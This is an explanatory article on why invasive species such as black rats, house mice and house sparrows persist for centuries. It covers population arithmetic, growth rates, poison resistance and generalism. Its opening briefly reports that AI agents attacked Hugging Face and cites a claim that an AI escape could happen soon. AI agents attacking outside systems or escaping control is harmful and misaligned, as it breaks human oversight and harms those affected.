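# Why Some Invasive Species Last for Centuries, and Whether Rogue AI Agents Would

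## What it means for an invader to persist for centuries

An invasive species is an organism that people have carried beyond its earlier range and that now breeds and spreads there without further releases. Some invaders reach enormous numbers within a few years and then collapse. The zebra mussel, a small freshwater shellfish, often does this. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual sequence, in which the zebra mussel reaches new water first, multiplies, and a few years later gives way to the quagga mussel, a relative that spreads less readily but usually wins the competition. Other invaders persist, such as the black rat, which came to Europe from Asia, had probably reached the western Mediterranean by the end of the first millennium BC, and still lives in Europe.

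People now ask which of these two courses AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools) might follow. They ask because agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) took the attack as a sign that an AI escape could happen soon.

Fast breeding, a broad diet and a habit of living off people could most obviously explain the difference between the rat and the mussel. We can't tell whether any of them does until we define "lasting", which can describe several quite different histories.

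### From arrival to spread

Biologists divide an invasion into stages. Introduction is the release of a species into a new environment, either on purpose (fish farming, gardening, pest control) or by accident (ballast water, contaminated cargo). Establishment follows when the population has grown large enough to sustain itself with no more arrivals. Spread is the later expansion of its range. Not all introduced populations establish, as *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* points out, and not all established ones spread. *The spread of non‐native species*, a recent review, finds no widely accepted threshold for spread, so in practice biologists class a species as either spreading or not.

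*Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* summarises the standard scheme, in which an invader faces a series of barriers (geography, captivity, survival, reproduction, dispersal and environment). The scheme allows for invasions that fail and populations that boom and bust, but it has no stage after spread, so a rat population that has occupied the same port for six hundred years is at the same stage as a beetle that finished spreading last summer. Persistence therefore needs its own definition, and here it means the continued presence of a population in a region, whether its numbers are high or low.

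### Boom and bust

The kind of boom-bust that most interests invasion biologists has four phases: a quiet period before the invasion takes off, a rapid rise, a rapid fall, and then a long period at zero or well below the peak. Strayer and colleagues call this the solitary form, to distinguish it from repeated booms and busts. They don't define it numerically, because the life cycles of a forest tree and a water flea differ so much in speed that no single rate of decline would be dramatic for both.

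Other biologists have set numerical thresholds for a collapse anyway. Simberloff and Gibbons, whose survey of collapsed invaders Strayer and colleagues discuss, required a population to fall by at least 90% in less than 30 years, and concluded that spontaneous crashes are a minor phenomenon. Aagaard and Lockwood, who studied introduced birds, required a 90% fall within ten years of the peak, and concluded that severe declines may be common. Different definitions and sparse data probably explain much of the disagreement.

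The last of the four phases means that a population can both bust and persist. It can lose 95% of its numbers and then remain at the lower level for three centuries. When the question is about persistence over centuries, only populations that end at zero count as failures.

What happens after an invader's population crashes depends on what caused the crash. Predators, parasites or diseases may start attacking an invader that had escaped its old ones. A later invader, such as the quagga mussel, may displace an earlier one. Some invaders make their own habitat less suitable. Smooth cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary expanded for five years and then declined, as its beds trapped sediment and the tide covered them for less and less time. The effects of inbreeding can appear late in a population with few founders. People also trap, poison and harvest invaders, although harvesting keeps numbers down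 only while it continues. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on boom-busts among non-native species, of which 16 had demonstrated a cause and 35 had only proposed one.

Heavier losses don't always produce a bust. Over the first twenty years of the zebra mussel invasion in the Hudson River, yearly mortality rose from 46% to more than 99%, partly because native blue crabs ate more of them. This did not reduce the number of mussels in the river, because enough young ones settled each year to make up the loss. Strayer and colleagues suspect that busts are more likely on islands and in lakes than in open, connected places, because surplus animals can't leave an island or lake and new genes seldom arrive. They say this hypothesis still needs testing.

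Researchers usually measure the size of a population bust by comparing the highest count on record with a later low, but Strayer and colleagues warn against this method. They tested it on simulated populations whose true course they knew, including some that rose to a plateau and stayed there. When they added random error to the counts, the method often showed busts where there were none and exaggerated many of the real ones. Noisy counts and short records made these errors worse.

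Random counting errors can make a stable population appear to collapse. If a population holds steady at 1,000 animals and each year's count is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 300, the highest of the first ten counts will be about 1,460 on average and the lowest of the next ten about 540, an apparent fall of 63%. Averaging the counts over several years only partly helps. Of the 29 papers in the review that gave a size for the decline, 9 reported between 50% and 74%, a range in which this error could seriously distort the result. Another 10 reported more than 98%, which noise alone is unlikely to explain. In the simulations, a test for a lasting shift in the average level did better and raised few false alarms.

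The records are also too short to show persistence over centuries. Of the 54 papers for which the reviewers could establish the length of the record, 22 used ten or fewer years of data, and only 3 used more than eighty. Such counts can reveal a population crash, but they can't show that a species has been present since Roman times, so biologists use bones, DNA and old documents for that.

### Three ways of staying

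Suppose a town is said to have had rats for a thousand years. One line of rats may have lived there without a gap. Or the town's rats may have died out several times and newcomers from elsewhere replaced them, which biologists call recolonisation. The claim may also be about the region, which always had rats somewhere, even if any given town often had none.

A species can persist across a continent even if its population in a particular place dies out or is replaced. Black rats, for example, have probably been in Europe continuously since the 1st century, but probably not in York. Yu, Jamieson and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeogenomic analysis of black rat (Rattus rattus) reveals multiple European introductions*, sequenced DNA from rat bones of the 1st to the 17th centuries and found that one population had replaced another in temperate Europe between the 6th and 10th centuries. Black rats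 reappeared at York in the 9th or 10th century after what may have been a complete absence from Britain.

DNA from living animals is a poor guide to whether a species has stayed at a site continuously or died out and returned. *Commensal Rats and Humans* (Puckett, Orton and Munshi-South, 2020) explains that if rats occupied a site, vanished and came back, a model based on the present animals will underestimate how long ago the species first lived there. If the earlier rats left no descendants, the DNA of living rats holds no trace of them. Excavated bones from two layers prove that rats were present at two different times, but leave it uncertain whether they were there in between.

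An invader stays in a place without a break only if its population survives every bad year on its own. If newcomers keep arriving, as rats do by ship and cart, even a fragile population can look permanent, because the newcomers recolonise the place after it dies out.

A shrinking population still counts as persistent until it is gone, although the trend helps predict how much longer it will last. House sparrow numbers have fallen across much of the bird's native range since the 1970s, and black rats became scarcer in Europe after the brown rat arrived, but both species are still there.

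### Four species with long records

The house mouse, brown rat, black rat and house sparrow have lived close enough to people, for long enough, that biologists can roughly date their spread. All four are commensal, meaning that they live on food or shelter that people provide unintentionally. In the table below, the dates for the house mouse and brown rat come from Puckett and colleagues, those for the black rat mainly from Yu and colleagues, and those for the sparrow mainly from Hanson, Mathews and colleagues (2020), in *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology*. The two "after 1492" entries are the earliest possible dates based on the history of Atlantic shipping, not dates of finds.

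| Species | Origin | Arrival in Europe | Arrival in the Americas | Present status | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House mouse | Commensal in the Levant from about 13,000 BC | Eastern Mediterranean with early farming; western and temperate Europe only later | After 1492, by ship | Worldwide | Mainly bones |
| Black rat | South Asia | Western Mediterranean by the late first millennium BC; most of Europe by the 13th century AD | After 1492, by ship | Worldwide, but much reduced in temperate Europe | Bones and ancient DNA |
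| Brown rat | Northern China and Mongolia | By the 18th century | In Ontario by the 19th century | Worldwide; the dominant rat of temperate Europe | Documents and modern DNA; few studies of bones |
| House sparrow | Middle East; commensal for some 10,000 years | With farming, over the last few thousand years | 1851, New York | Every continent except Antarctica; declining in parts of its range | Release records in the Americas; comparison of living subspecies in Eurasia |

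All four do more than barely survive. *Genomic Analysis Reveals Subdivision of Black Rats (Rattus rattus) in India* ranks black rats and house mice as the world's most widespread and destructive invasive species. *Genetic Adaptation in New York City Rats* (Harpak, Garud and colleagues, 2020) describes brown rats as thriving in cities.

The dates vary in reliability. The sparrow's is the firmest because people released the birds deliberately and recorded it, with about 135 recorded releases or transfers in North America alone, including failures. The brown rat's European date is the weakest. It comes from documents, which show only that the rat had arrived by then, and it may have arrived earlier. Bones could give an earlier date, but nobody can reliably tell brown rats from black rats by the shape of any bone below the skull. Puckett and colleagues suspect that archaeologists have labelled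 early finds "black rat" partly because they expected black rats. Rats also burrow, so a recent skeleton can end up in an ancient layer. Radiocarbon dating the bone itself could reveal this, but the method is least precise for the eighteenth to early twentieth centuries, the period that matters for the brown rat. A newer technique identifies the species from collagen, a protein in the bone, and should help with the labelling.

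These invaders have also persisted for very different lengths of time. Black rats have lived in Europe for about two thousand years, with a serious interruption, and brown rats for perhaps three hundred. House sparrows have lived in New York for 175 years, so "centuries" is a slight exaggeration in their case.

### Is the house sparrow an invader?

The house sparrow is clearly not native to the Americas, since people shipped it across an ocean and released it there. Hanson and colleagues count it as native everywhere in Europe except Italy, which has its own sparrow, yet it seems to have spread through Europe with farming. *Beak and skull shapes of human commensal and non-commensal house sparrows* traces the bird's attachment to people to the rise of farming in the Middle East, and its expansion to the later spread of farming across Eurasia. One Central Asian subspecies apparently still lives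 as the bird did before that attachment, migrating, eating wild grass seeds and avoiding settlements. House sparrows colonised northern and eastern Europe as late as the early 1800s, only a few decades before the New York release, but they are still counted as native there.

The difference is how the bird arrived. *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, which proposes a standard vocabulary, reserves "non-native" for species transported beyond their natural range. Sparrows flew into Europe on their own, through land that farmers had already altered to suit them. By this definition, the same bird, with much the same diet and reliance on people, is an invader in one city and a native in another. That seems acceptable as long as nobody uses the label to explain why the bird persists.

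Another part of that vocabulary suits long persistence less well because it reserves "invasive" for established populations that have recently spread or are spreading rapidly. An old population would lose the label once it had filled the available territory, even if it still raided granaries. For a question about centuries, it makes more sense to call a species an invader if people carried it in and it then established and spread, whether or not it is still spreading. The European sparrow falls outside that definition but remains useful evidence of how living off people benefits a species.

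### How small the yearly risk has to be

A little arithmetic shows how demanding two centuries are. Suppose that a population faces the same chance *p* of dying out in every year. Its chance of surviving one year is 1 − *p*, and its chance of surviving 200 years in a row is that number multiplied by itself 200 times. For an even chance of lasting,

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.5, \qquad p = 1 - 0.5^{1/200} \approx 0.0035.$$

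For a population to have an even chance of lasting 200 years, its yearly risk of dying out can be no more than about 0.35%, or one in 289. At a yearly risk of 1%, its chance of lasting that long is 13%, and at 5% it is about 1 in 28,500. An even chance of lasting a thousand years requires a yearly risk of about 0.07%.

In practice, the risk of extinction varies from year to year. A newly arrived population of a few dozen animals is in far more danger than the same population once it reaches ten thousand. A single year with a 50% risk of extinction limits the chance of surviving two centuries to 50%, even if the other 199 years carry no risk. The worst years are therefore a much better guide than the average year to whether a species will last.

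The odds also depend on what counts as persisting. If ten towns have no traffic between them and the rats in each face a 1% yearly risk of dying out, any one town has a 13% chance of keeping its rats for 200 years without a break, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 76%. A single town with a yearly risk of 5% has only a 1 in 28,500 chance of an unbroken 200 years. But if there is a 20% chance each year that a ship or cart brings new rats whenever the town has none, it will have rats in about 80% of years over the long run. An archaeologist who dug there would find rat bones at most levels and could easily mistake them for the remains of one continuous population.

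Both results assume that the ten towns lose their rats independently of one another and that an empty town has a source of new rats. If the rats in every town live on the same grain trade and travel with it, the failure of that trade raises the risk of extinction in every town in the same years and also stops new rats from arriving. Yu and colleagues list the breakdown of the Roman Empire, along with plague and a cooling climate, among the possible reasons black rats nearly vanished from Europe.

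## Rapid reproduction

A female house mouse can have a litter about once a month, and her daughters can breed at two months old. Breeding this fast may help explain why people have never got rid of mice, but speed alone doesn't seem to determine which invaders last. The house sparrow has also lasted, though it breeds far more slowly, and some invaders that multiplied very quickly have collapsed.

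Biologists measure how fast a population can grow by its growth rate, *r*, which is births minus deaths per individual per year when resources do not limit growth. At a constant *r*, a population multiplies by *e*^*r* each year, where *e* is about 2.718. It grows by 35% a year at *r* = 0.3 and 55-fold at *r* = 4, which is roughly the rate house mice can reach when food is plentiful.

Three things determine *r*: how many young a female has, how many of them survive, and how soon the survivors start breeding. To see the effect of breeding age, suppose each female leaves two daughters that live to breed, so the population doubles every generation. If a generation takes six months, the population quadruples in a year, but if it takes two years, the population grows by only 41% a year. Breeding age and growth rate are linked closely enough that Hone, Duncan and Forsyth, in *Estimates of maximum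 annual population growth rates of mammals*, use the age at which females first breed to estimate a species' maximum growth rate when it can't be measured in the field. They warn that these estimates have wide margins of error.

The figures below are rounded, typical values for wild animals with enough to eat. Climate, season and food change them a good deal.

| Species | Young per litter (eggs per clutch for the sparrow) | Litters or broods per year | Age at first breeding |
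|---|---|---|---|
| House mouse | 5–8 | 5–10 | 6–8 weeks |
| Brown rat | 6–9 | 3–6 | 2–3 months |
| Black rat | 5–8 | 3–5 | 3–4 months |
| House sparrow | 4–5 | 2–3 | About 1 year |

A pair of sparrows lays perhaps eleven eggs a year, while a well-fed mouse can have about fifty young. Young sparrows also don't breed until the following spring. A growth rate like that of mice therefore can't explain why sparrows persist.

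No population keeps growing at its maximum rate for long. One that grew by just 5% a year would be 17,000 times larger after two centuries. When biologists counted unmanaged populations of house mice, rabbits and foxes in Australia, the average yearly growth rate of each species was indistinguishable from zero. A high *r* matters most when a population is far below the number its resources can sustain, which happens when the first few animals arrive and again whenever something kills most of them. Fast breeding can also help a population evolve.

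### Getting through the first generations

If ten rats come ashore from a ship, a few accidents may be enough for them all to die without leaving descendants, even in a place that suits rats well. The simplest way to calculate this risk is to assume that each animal gives birth at an average rate *b* and dies at an average rate *d*, independently of the others.

Let *q* be the chance that one founder's line eventually dies out. Either the founder dies before reproducing, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), and the line ends. Or it reproduces first, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*), and there are now two animals whose lines must both die out, which has probability *q*². So

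$$q = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,q^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. When births exceed deaths, *d*/*b* is the correct one. With *n* founders, all *n* lines have to fail, so the chance that the population dies out is

$$P(\text{extinction}) = \left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^{n}.$$

A species with 1.2 births and 1.0 deaths per animal per year has an *r* of 0.2, and so does a species with 3.0 births and 2.8 deaths. Their populations grow equally fast on average, but ten founders die out with a probability of 16% in the first species and 50% in the second. The second species has far more births and deaths for the same average growth, so its numbers fluctuate more widely, and wide fluctuations can easily bring a small population to zero.

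At a given *r*, faster turnover therefore harms founders. A higher birth rate helps if deaths don't rise too. With 3.0 births and 1.0 deaths per year, the risk to ten founders falls to about 1 in 59,000. A larger founding group also helps. With fifty founders, the risk is about 1 in 9,000 for the first species and 3% for the second.

The formula leaves out some important dangers. It treats animals as if they reproduced alone, so for rats it makes more sense to count females and assume that they find mates, but a few rats on a large coast may not find any. It also assumes that each animal survives and reproduces independently of the others, but a hard winter can kill the whole group at once.

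Vall-llosera and his co-authors built a more detailed simulation for birds, reported in his doctoral thesis, *Avian invasions* (2012). They varied the growth rate and the number of founders, from 2 to 100, and simulated 5,000 populations for a century under each set of conditions. Faster growth raised the proportion that survived. But random births and deaths were an important cause of extinction only when there were very few founders, and once a population could grow by more than 30% a year, its chance of surviving quickly approached certainty. These results suggest that a high *r* helps new arrivals only briefly, and that growing extremely fast adds little over growing fast.

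### What introductions show

If fast breeding helps small founding groups survive, fast breeders should establish themselves more often than slow ones. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of species that people have moved around the world. It holds for mammals, amphibians and reptiles, but birds show a different pattern.

*The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* covers 518 species with complete breeding data, 172 of which people had introduced outside their native range. At each stage of invasion, it compares the species that succeeded with those that reached the same stage and failed. Its statistical model accounts for shared ancestry, because closely related species don't provide independent evidence. Among 149 introduced species whose fate was clear, those with larger litters were more likely to establish, and each extra young per litter raised the relative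 probability by 3.8%. In the next comparison, of 74 established species, larger litters also favoured spread. More litters per year seemed to favour it too, but the evidence was weaker.

People tended to introduce mammals with large, frequent litters and long breeding lives, possibly because they wanted game animals and animals that were easy to find, transport and breed. Comparing invasive mammals with all other mammals would mix the effect of this choice with the effect of breeding after release, which is why it matters to compare each stage separately.

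Allen, Street and Capellini (2017), in *Fast life history traits promote invasion success in amphibians and reptiles*, applied the same method to 147 amphibians and 402 reptiles. Amphibians with large clutches or small bodies established more often. In reptiles, the number of clutches per year mattered more than their size, and each extra clutch raised the probability of establishment by 2.8%. Amphibians that matured early and reptiles with short breeding lives were more likely to spread. These traits are all part of a fast life history, but none predicted success at every stage in both groups. The evidence on spread is thin, since only 11 amphibians and 11 reptiles had spread.

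Neither analysis provides much evidence about survival over centuries. Both count a species as established if at least one introduced population lasted as long as the species' maximum lifespan, which is about four years for a house mouse. Releasing a species in more places also makes it more likely to qualify, even if most of the populations fail. A species with a 20% chance of establishing in any one place has an 89% chance of at least one success if released in ten. However, the researchers included the number of release sites in their models and found that it predicted success in all three groups.

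Fast breeding is also not a requirement. *Introduction, spread, and impacts of invasive alien mammal species in Europe* (Tedeschi, Biancolini and colleagues, 2021) reviews 16 established mammals that the European Union lists as invasive or that experts have proposed for listing. The muskrat, which has 6.4 young per litter and 2.6 litters a year, has invaded at least 27 countries. So has the American mink, which has one litter a year. The sika deer has a single young once a year, but it first appeared in the United Kingdom in 1860 and is still established in Europe. The review covers only successful invaders, so it can't be used to estimate how often slow breeders fail.

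### Why birds differ

The bird analysis in Vall-llosera's thesis is an early version of a 2012 *Science* paper he wrote with Daniel Sol and other colleagues. The paper covers 2,760 introductions of 428 species. It counts 1,292 of those introductions as successful, meaning that the population persisted for at least 20 years without declining. The team estimated each species' maximum growth rate from its age at first breeding, number of young and lifespan, and found no reliable relationship between that rate and success. Species with larger clutches did worse, but this effect disappeared once the team accounted for the size of the founding group and the bird's relative brain size.

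The number of breeding attempts was a much better predictor. Vall-llosera used a measure called brood value, which is high when a bird concentrates its lifetime's breeding in a few attempts and low when it spreads it over many:

$$\text{brood value} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{\text{broods per year} \times \text{years of breeding life}}\right).$$

A bird that raises one brood a year for two years loses half its lifetime's breeding if one nest fails, while a bird that raises three broods a year for ten years loses only one of thirty attempts, or about 3%. Birds of the second kind established populations more often. This makes sense because a newcomer doesn't yet know which nest sites are safe or where the food is, and a bird with many attempts ahead of it can skip a bad season and use the time to explore.

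A bird can make many breeding attempts by breeding often within a year or by living for many years, and the most successful birds tended to do both. Birds that bred only once a year but lived very long also did well. The house sparrow, which has two or three broods a year, seems to lean towards doing both, but the measure relies on maximum lifespan, and most wild sparrows die long before they reach it.

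According to the researchers' own summary in the university science magazine UABDivulga, *Los secretos para ser una espècie invasora de éxito* (2012), rapid growth still helps when the founders are very few and the new environment isn't very dangerous. It may also matter more in animals that are worse than birds at exploring and changing their behaviour.

Allen and colleagues suggest some reasons why birds might differ. Birds live unusually long for their size, and in demographic models high fecundity raises the risk of extinction for long-lived species but not for short-lived ones. Juvenile death rates also exceed adult rates by much more in reptiles, amphibians and rodents than in birds, so populations of these three groups depend on a few adults that can breed prolifically after a bad year. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other. Methods could also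 account for part of the difference, because the bird analysis counts every introduction separately, while the others record only whether a species ever succeeded.

*Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide* finds that success in birds depends mainly on conditions at the site, especially a suitable climate and the presence of other groups of alien species. Species traits and the number of founders matter less, but still count. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, also argue from 832 introductions that the number of founders is not the primary factor. Vall-llosera's analysis, which also had founder numbers for 832 introductions, found that larger releases succeeded more often. The two findings are compatible, since the number of founders can have a clear effect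 without being the main factor.

### Recovering after losses

Once a population is established, fast breeding has a different use. It shortens the time that the population spends at low numbers after a flood, an epidemic or a poisoning campaign. The usual model for this is logistic growth, in which a population of size *N* grows more slowly as it approaches the carrying capacity *K*, the number that the available resources can sustain:

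$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right).$$

Solving the equation gives the time needed to recover from 10% of *K* to 90% of it:

$$t = \frac{\ln 81}{r} \approx \frac{4.4}{r}.$$

If a town kills nine out of ten of its mice, the population can almost fully recover by the following year. A recovery of this size takes 1.1 years at a growth rate of *r* = 4, and 15 years at *r* = 0.3, which is closer to the rate for a deer.

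Killing more of them delays the recovery by surprisingly little. Each further tenfold reduction, from 10% of *K* to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, adds a delay of ln 10/*r*, which is about seven months for the mice and nearly eight years for the deer.

Persistence depends on whether the population recovers before the next disaster. Suppose something kills 90% of the animals every five years. To break even, the survivors must multiply tenfold between disasters, which requires an *r* of at least ln 10/5, or about 0.46. At *r* = 0.3, the population is smaller after each disaster until it disappears. At *r* = 4, it spends nearly four of every five years close to full strength. Since lasting for centuries depends mostly on the worst years, a high *r* seems most valuable for letting the population recover from one bad year before the next.

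Real populations rebound in roughly this way. *Population dynamics of house mice without mammalian predators and competitors* describes five years of trapping at two fenced forest sites in New Zealand, where mice lived without other mammals. When nobody controlled the mice, their density at one site rose to between 30 and 46 per hectare each year after summer breeding. Biologists who studied black rats around village houses found that those living outdoors bred less as their density increased, so trapping some may allow the rest to breed more.

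Steady control works only if it outpaces breeding. If people remove animals at a constant rate *m* per individual, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right) - mN,$$

and as long as *m* is smaller than *r* the population settles at

$$N^{*} = K\left(1 - \frac{m}{r}\right).$$

With *r* = 4 and *m* = 2, half the usual number of animals remain indefinitely, however many years the trapping goes on. To drive the population steadily down to nothing, *m* has to exceed *r*. (If the two are exactly equal, the population still declines, but ever more slowly.)

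Managers usually think in yearly percentages, and Hone and colleagues estimate maximum growth rates largely to work out what proportion of a population people must remove each year to stop it growing. In the simplest case the proportion is 1 − *e*^−*r*, which is 26% at *r* = 0.3 and 98% at *r* = 4. Of the three species in the Australian counts, the fox needed the least effort, but stopping its maximum growth still required removing about 65% of the population a year.

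A population that loses every animal cannot recover, however high its growth rate. That is why people who want to clear rats from an island try to poison all of them in one short campaign instead of thinning them out year after year. A high *r* also doesn't help if *K* collapses. When the food is gone for good, a fast-breeding population can't recover, and it may run out sooner because it eats through the supply faster.

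### Evolving resistance to poison

Rats and mice have also survived poisoning by evolving resistance. Most modern rodent poisons are anticoagulants, which stop the blood from clotting. The body needs vitamin K to make clotting proteins, and an enzyme recycles the vitamin after each use. Warfarin and related poisons block that enzyme, so the animal bleeds to death several days later. The delay makes the poison more effective, because rats that fell ill straight after eating would learn to avoid the bait.

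People began using warfarin against rodents around 1950. By 1958 brown rats on a Scottish farm were surviving it, and resistant house mice turned up in Britain soon afterwards. Many resistant rodents carry a change in *Vkorc1*, the gene for the enzyme that recycles vitamin K, that keeps the enzyme working despite the poison. Chemists responded in the 1970s with stronger anticoagulants, but some rats and mice now resist some of those too. Resistance can be a disadvantage where nobody is using poison, because certain resistant rats need more vitamin K in their food.

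Short generations speed up this kind of evolution. Suppose that 1 animal in 10,000 is resistant at the start, and that under constant poisoning a resistant animal leaves twice as many offspring as a susceptible one. If we ignore that each animal carries two copies of the gene, the ratio of resistant to susceptible animals doubles every generation, and resistant animals make up half the population after about 13 generations. That takes about five and a half years for rats with five-month generations, and about 66 years for an animal with five-year generations.

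The speed comes from the length of a generation, which is only one component of *r*, but the other components help indirectly. A population that rebounds after each round of poisoning stays large enough to contain a few resistant animals and produces many young in which a useful mutation could appear, while a population reduced to a dozen animals will probably have neither advantage.

A useful gene can also come from another species. The Algerian mouse lives in south-western Europe and North Africa. It and the house mouse separated more than a million years ago, and many of their male hybrids are sterile, but female hybrids can breed with house mice. House mice acquired the Algerian mouse's version of *Vkorc1* through such matings, and it makes them resistant to anticoagulant poisons. This version existed before the poisons did, and Algerian mice may have evolved it because they eat a lot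 of seeds, which contain little vitamin K. It became useful to house mice once people started putting out poisoned bait, and it is now common among them in Spain, where both species live. Some house mice in Germany also carry it, far outside the Algerian mouse's range, so other house mice presumably brought it north.

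## Generalism

A population that permanently loses its usual food can survive if it can eat something else. Biologists call a species a generalist if it can use many foods or habitats, or change its behaviour to suit new ones. Rats fit this description well, since they eat grain, meat, snails and even soap. But the bones of nineteenth-century city rats suggest that their diets were very uniform, and house sparrows seldom live far from people, so generalism may not explain why these animals have lasted so long.

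### Diet, habitat and behaviour

A species can be a generalist in one respect and not in another. Monarch butterfly caterpillars eat only milkweeds and a few related plants, but the butterfly breeds in meadows, gardens and roadside ditches. The black rat in northern Europe eats almost anything but seldom lives far from buildings and ports. Flexible behaviour lets an animal add new foods or habitats within its lifetime. House sparrows at a New Zealand bus station learned to get into the café by fluttering in front of the sensor that opened the automatic doors.

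It also matters whether individual animals are flexible or only the species as a whole is. Suppose the rats in a port eat equal amounts of grain and fish. Every rat may eat both, or half may eat only grain and the other half only fish. If the grain ships stop coming, rats that already eat both can eat more fish, but rats that have only eaten grain will starve unless they learn to eat fish.

Populations specialised for different conditions can still help a species last across a region. House sparrows in Australia live in temperate, arid and tropical climates, and the genetic survey *Signatures of genetic adaptation to extremely varied Australian environments* found signs that they have adapted to these conditions. A single drought is unlikely to wipe out all of these populations, even if a bird from the wet coast would do badly in the desert. In mammals, *Intraspecific trait variation is correlated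 with establishment success of alien mammals* (Gonzalez-Suarez, Bacher and Jeschke, 2015) found that variation within a species is linked to whether it establishes, so a species' average traits don't fully predict its success.

### Why generalists should last longer

If a species lives on one food, anything that removes the food removes the species. A species with several foods can switch, so fewer changes can eliminate it. Suppose that each food fails in one year out of ten, that the failures are independent, and that any one food can carry the whole population through. With *k* foods, the yearly risk of extinction is the chance that all of them fail at once:

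$$p = 0.1^{k}.$$

With one food, the population's chance of lasting 200 years is less than one in a billion. With two foods it is 13%, and with three it is 82%.

This argument depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. The animals must be willing and able to switch foods before they starve, the other foods must support enough animals, and the foods must fail for separate reasons. The disadvantages of being a generalist must also not be too great, because an animal that can use many foods may be worse at using each one than a specialist is, and may lose out to specialists in ordinary years. Most of the research on introduced animals concerns their ability to switch.

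### Brain size and new environments

An animal that learns quickly should cope better in a place where food, shelter and predators are unfamiliar. Biologists can't give hundreds of species the same learning test, so they often use brain size relative to body size as a rough measure of behavioural flexibility.

*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) analysed about 445 introductions of 66 mammal species. Roughly three quarters of the introductions produced a persistent population. The study compared each species' brain size with the size expected for a mammal of its order and body weight, and allowed for the number of animals released, the region and the relatedness of the species. Mammals with relatively large brains established populations more often, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.005).

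The evidence that using many habitats helps a species establish was weaker (*p* = 0.078). Sol and his co-authors counted how many of nine habitat types each species used, from coasts to farmland and buildings. Their estimate implies that each extra habitat type multiplies the odds of establishing by about 1.3, but the margin of error runs from no effect to nearly double the odds. Whether a species ate plants, meat or both did not improve their predictions enough to stay in the final model, but this is a crude measure of diet that puts koalas and goats in the same category.

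Sol and other colleagues had already found the link with brain size in birds, using 645 introductions of 195 species. They also measured flexibility more directly, by how often ornithologists had reported a species finding a new way to feed. Inventive species did better, and this seemed to explain much of the advantage of a large brain. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* later reported a similar result for 247 introduced bird species. Reports of inventive feeding are easier to collect for birds that people watch a lot, so researchers have to correct for how much attention each species gets.

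Among the amphibians and reptiles covered by *Smart Moves*, larger-brained species were more successful in six of seven world regions, but smaller-brained species did better in Australasia. Food may be scarcer there, and a brain uses a lot of energy. If this explanation is right, the benefits of flexibility may not make up for the energy a large brain uses in places with little food.

*Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no evidence that, among parrot species seen in the continental United States, those with larger brains were more likely to establish (*p* = 0.341). The only clear predictor was the time since people first introduced the species. The researchers describe their model as cursory, and any effect of brain size is harder to detect because nearly all parrots have large brains for birds.

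All these results concern establishment. Sol and colleagues left out mammal introductions less than 20 years old, but 20 years is much shorter than two centuries. They also cite research on British birds by Susanne Shultz and others, who found that brain size and specialisation predicted long-term population trends. This comes closer to measuring persistence, though only over decades.

### Willingness to try new food

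An animal has to be willing to taste a new food before it can switch to it. *A taste for novelty in invading house sparrows, Passer domesticus* (Martin and Fitzgerald, 2005) compared house sparrows from a population that was still invading after 28 years with birds from a long-established one. The invading birds were quicker to approach and eat unfamiliar food. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because two populations can differ for many reasons, including climate and local diet.

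Sparrows in Kenya showed a similar difference within a single invasion. According to a meeting abstract from the Society for Integrative and Comparative Biology (SICB), birds at the edge of the expanding range were less afraid of new things and explored more than birds near the place of introduction. The Eurasian tree sparrow, a less successful invader than the house sparrow, also fits the pattern. *Eurasian tree sparrows are more food neophobic and habituate to novel objects* (2024) reports that it was more wary of new food than house sparrows had been in earlier experiments.

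Boldness may matter most soon after arrival. *Innovation and decreased neophobia drive invasion success in a widespread avian invader* points out that some traits stop being useful once a place is familiar, and can become harmful. The brown rat, for example, is a cautious animal that has lasted. Wild rats often avoid a new object for days and eat only a little of a new food at first, which protects them when people put out poison. To last for centuries, a species probably needs to accept new food when the old food runs out and be wary of new food the rest of the time.

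### How far generalists spread

If flexible habits help animals cope with new places, generalists might occupy more of the land that suits them. Häkkinen, Hodgson and Early (2023), in *Global terrestrial invasions*, tested this worldwide. For each species, they identified the combinations of temperature and rainfall in its native range, then mapped where these occur in the region it had invaded. They drew boundaries around the recorded sightings there and calculated what proportion of the suitable area lay inside those boundaries.

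The median species filled only 4% of the area with a suitable climate among mammals, 1% among birds and 5% among plants, although a quarter of the species had been established for more than 150 years. Birds and mammals filled more of that area when its parts were well connected. Bird species that travel further from their birthplace to breed also filled more, as did plants that had been established longer.

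The number of habitats a species used had no detectable effect in birds or mammals. Neither did relative brain size, which the researchers could test only in mammals. They concluded that reaching a new place matters more for these animals than interactions with native species or fast population growth.

This is evidence, though not very strong, against a large effect of generalism on spread. The final models had sample sizes of only 50 for birds and 46 for mammals, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The measure may also understate how far generalists have spread. If two species each occupy 100,000 square kilometres, one that could live in a million has filled 10% of its potential range, while one that could live in ten million has filled only 1%. Häkkinen and colleagues similarly suggest that the figure for birds is low because birds tolerate a wide range of climates in their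 native ranges and so have large potential ranges.

The researchers also excluded species whose new ranges rely exclusively on human activities, so their results provide little evidence about animals that depend entirely on towns. And a species can persist for centuries in a small part of its potential range.

### What city rats ate

Bones hold a rough record of an animal's diet. Nitrogen and carbon atoms come in lighter and heavier forms, called isotopes, and their proportions in bone depend on what the animal ate. The share of heavy nitrogen rises with each step up the food chain, so it is higher in animals that eat more meat. Heavy carbon helps distinguish maize from wheat and most other cool-climate crops.

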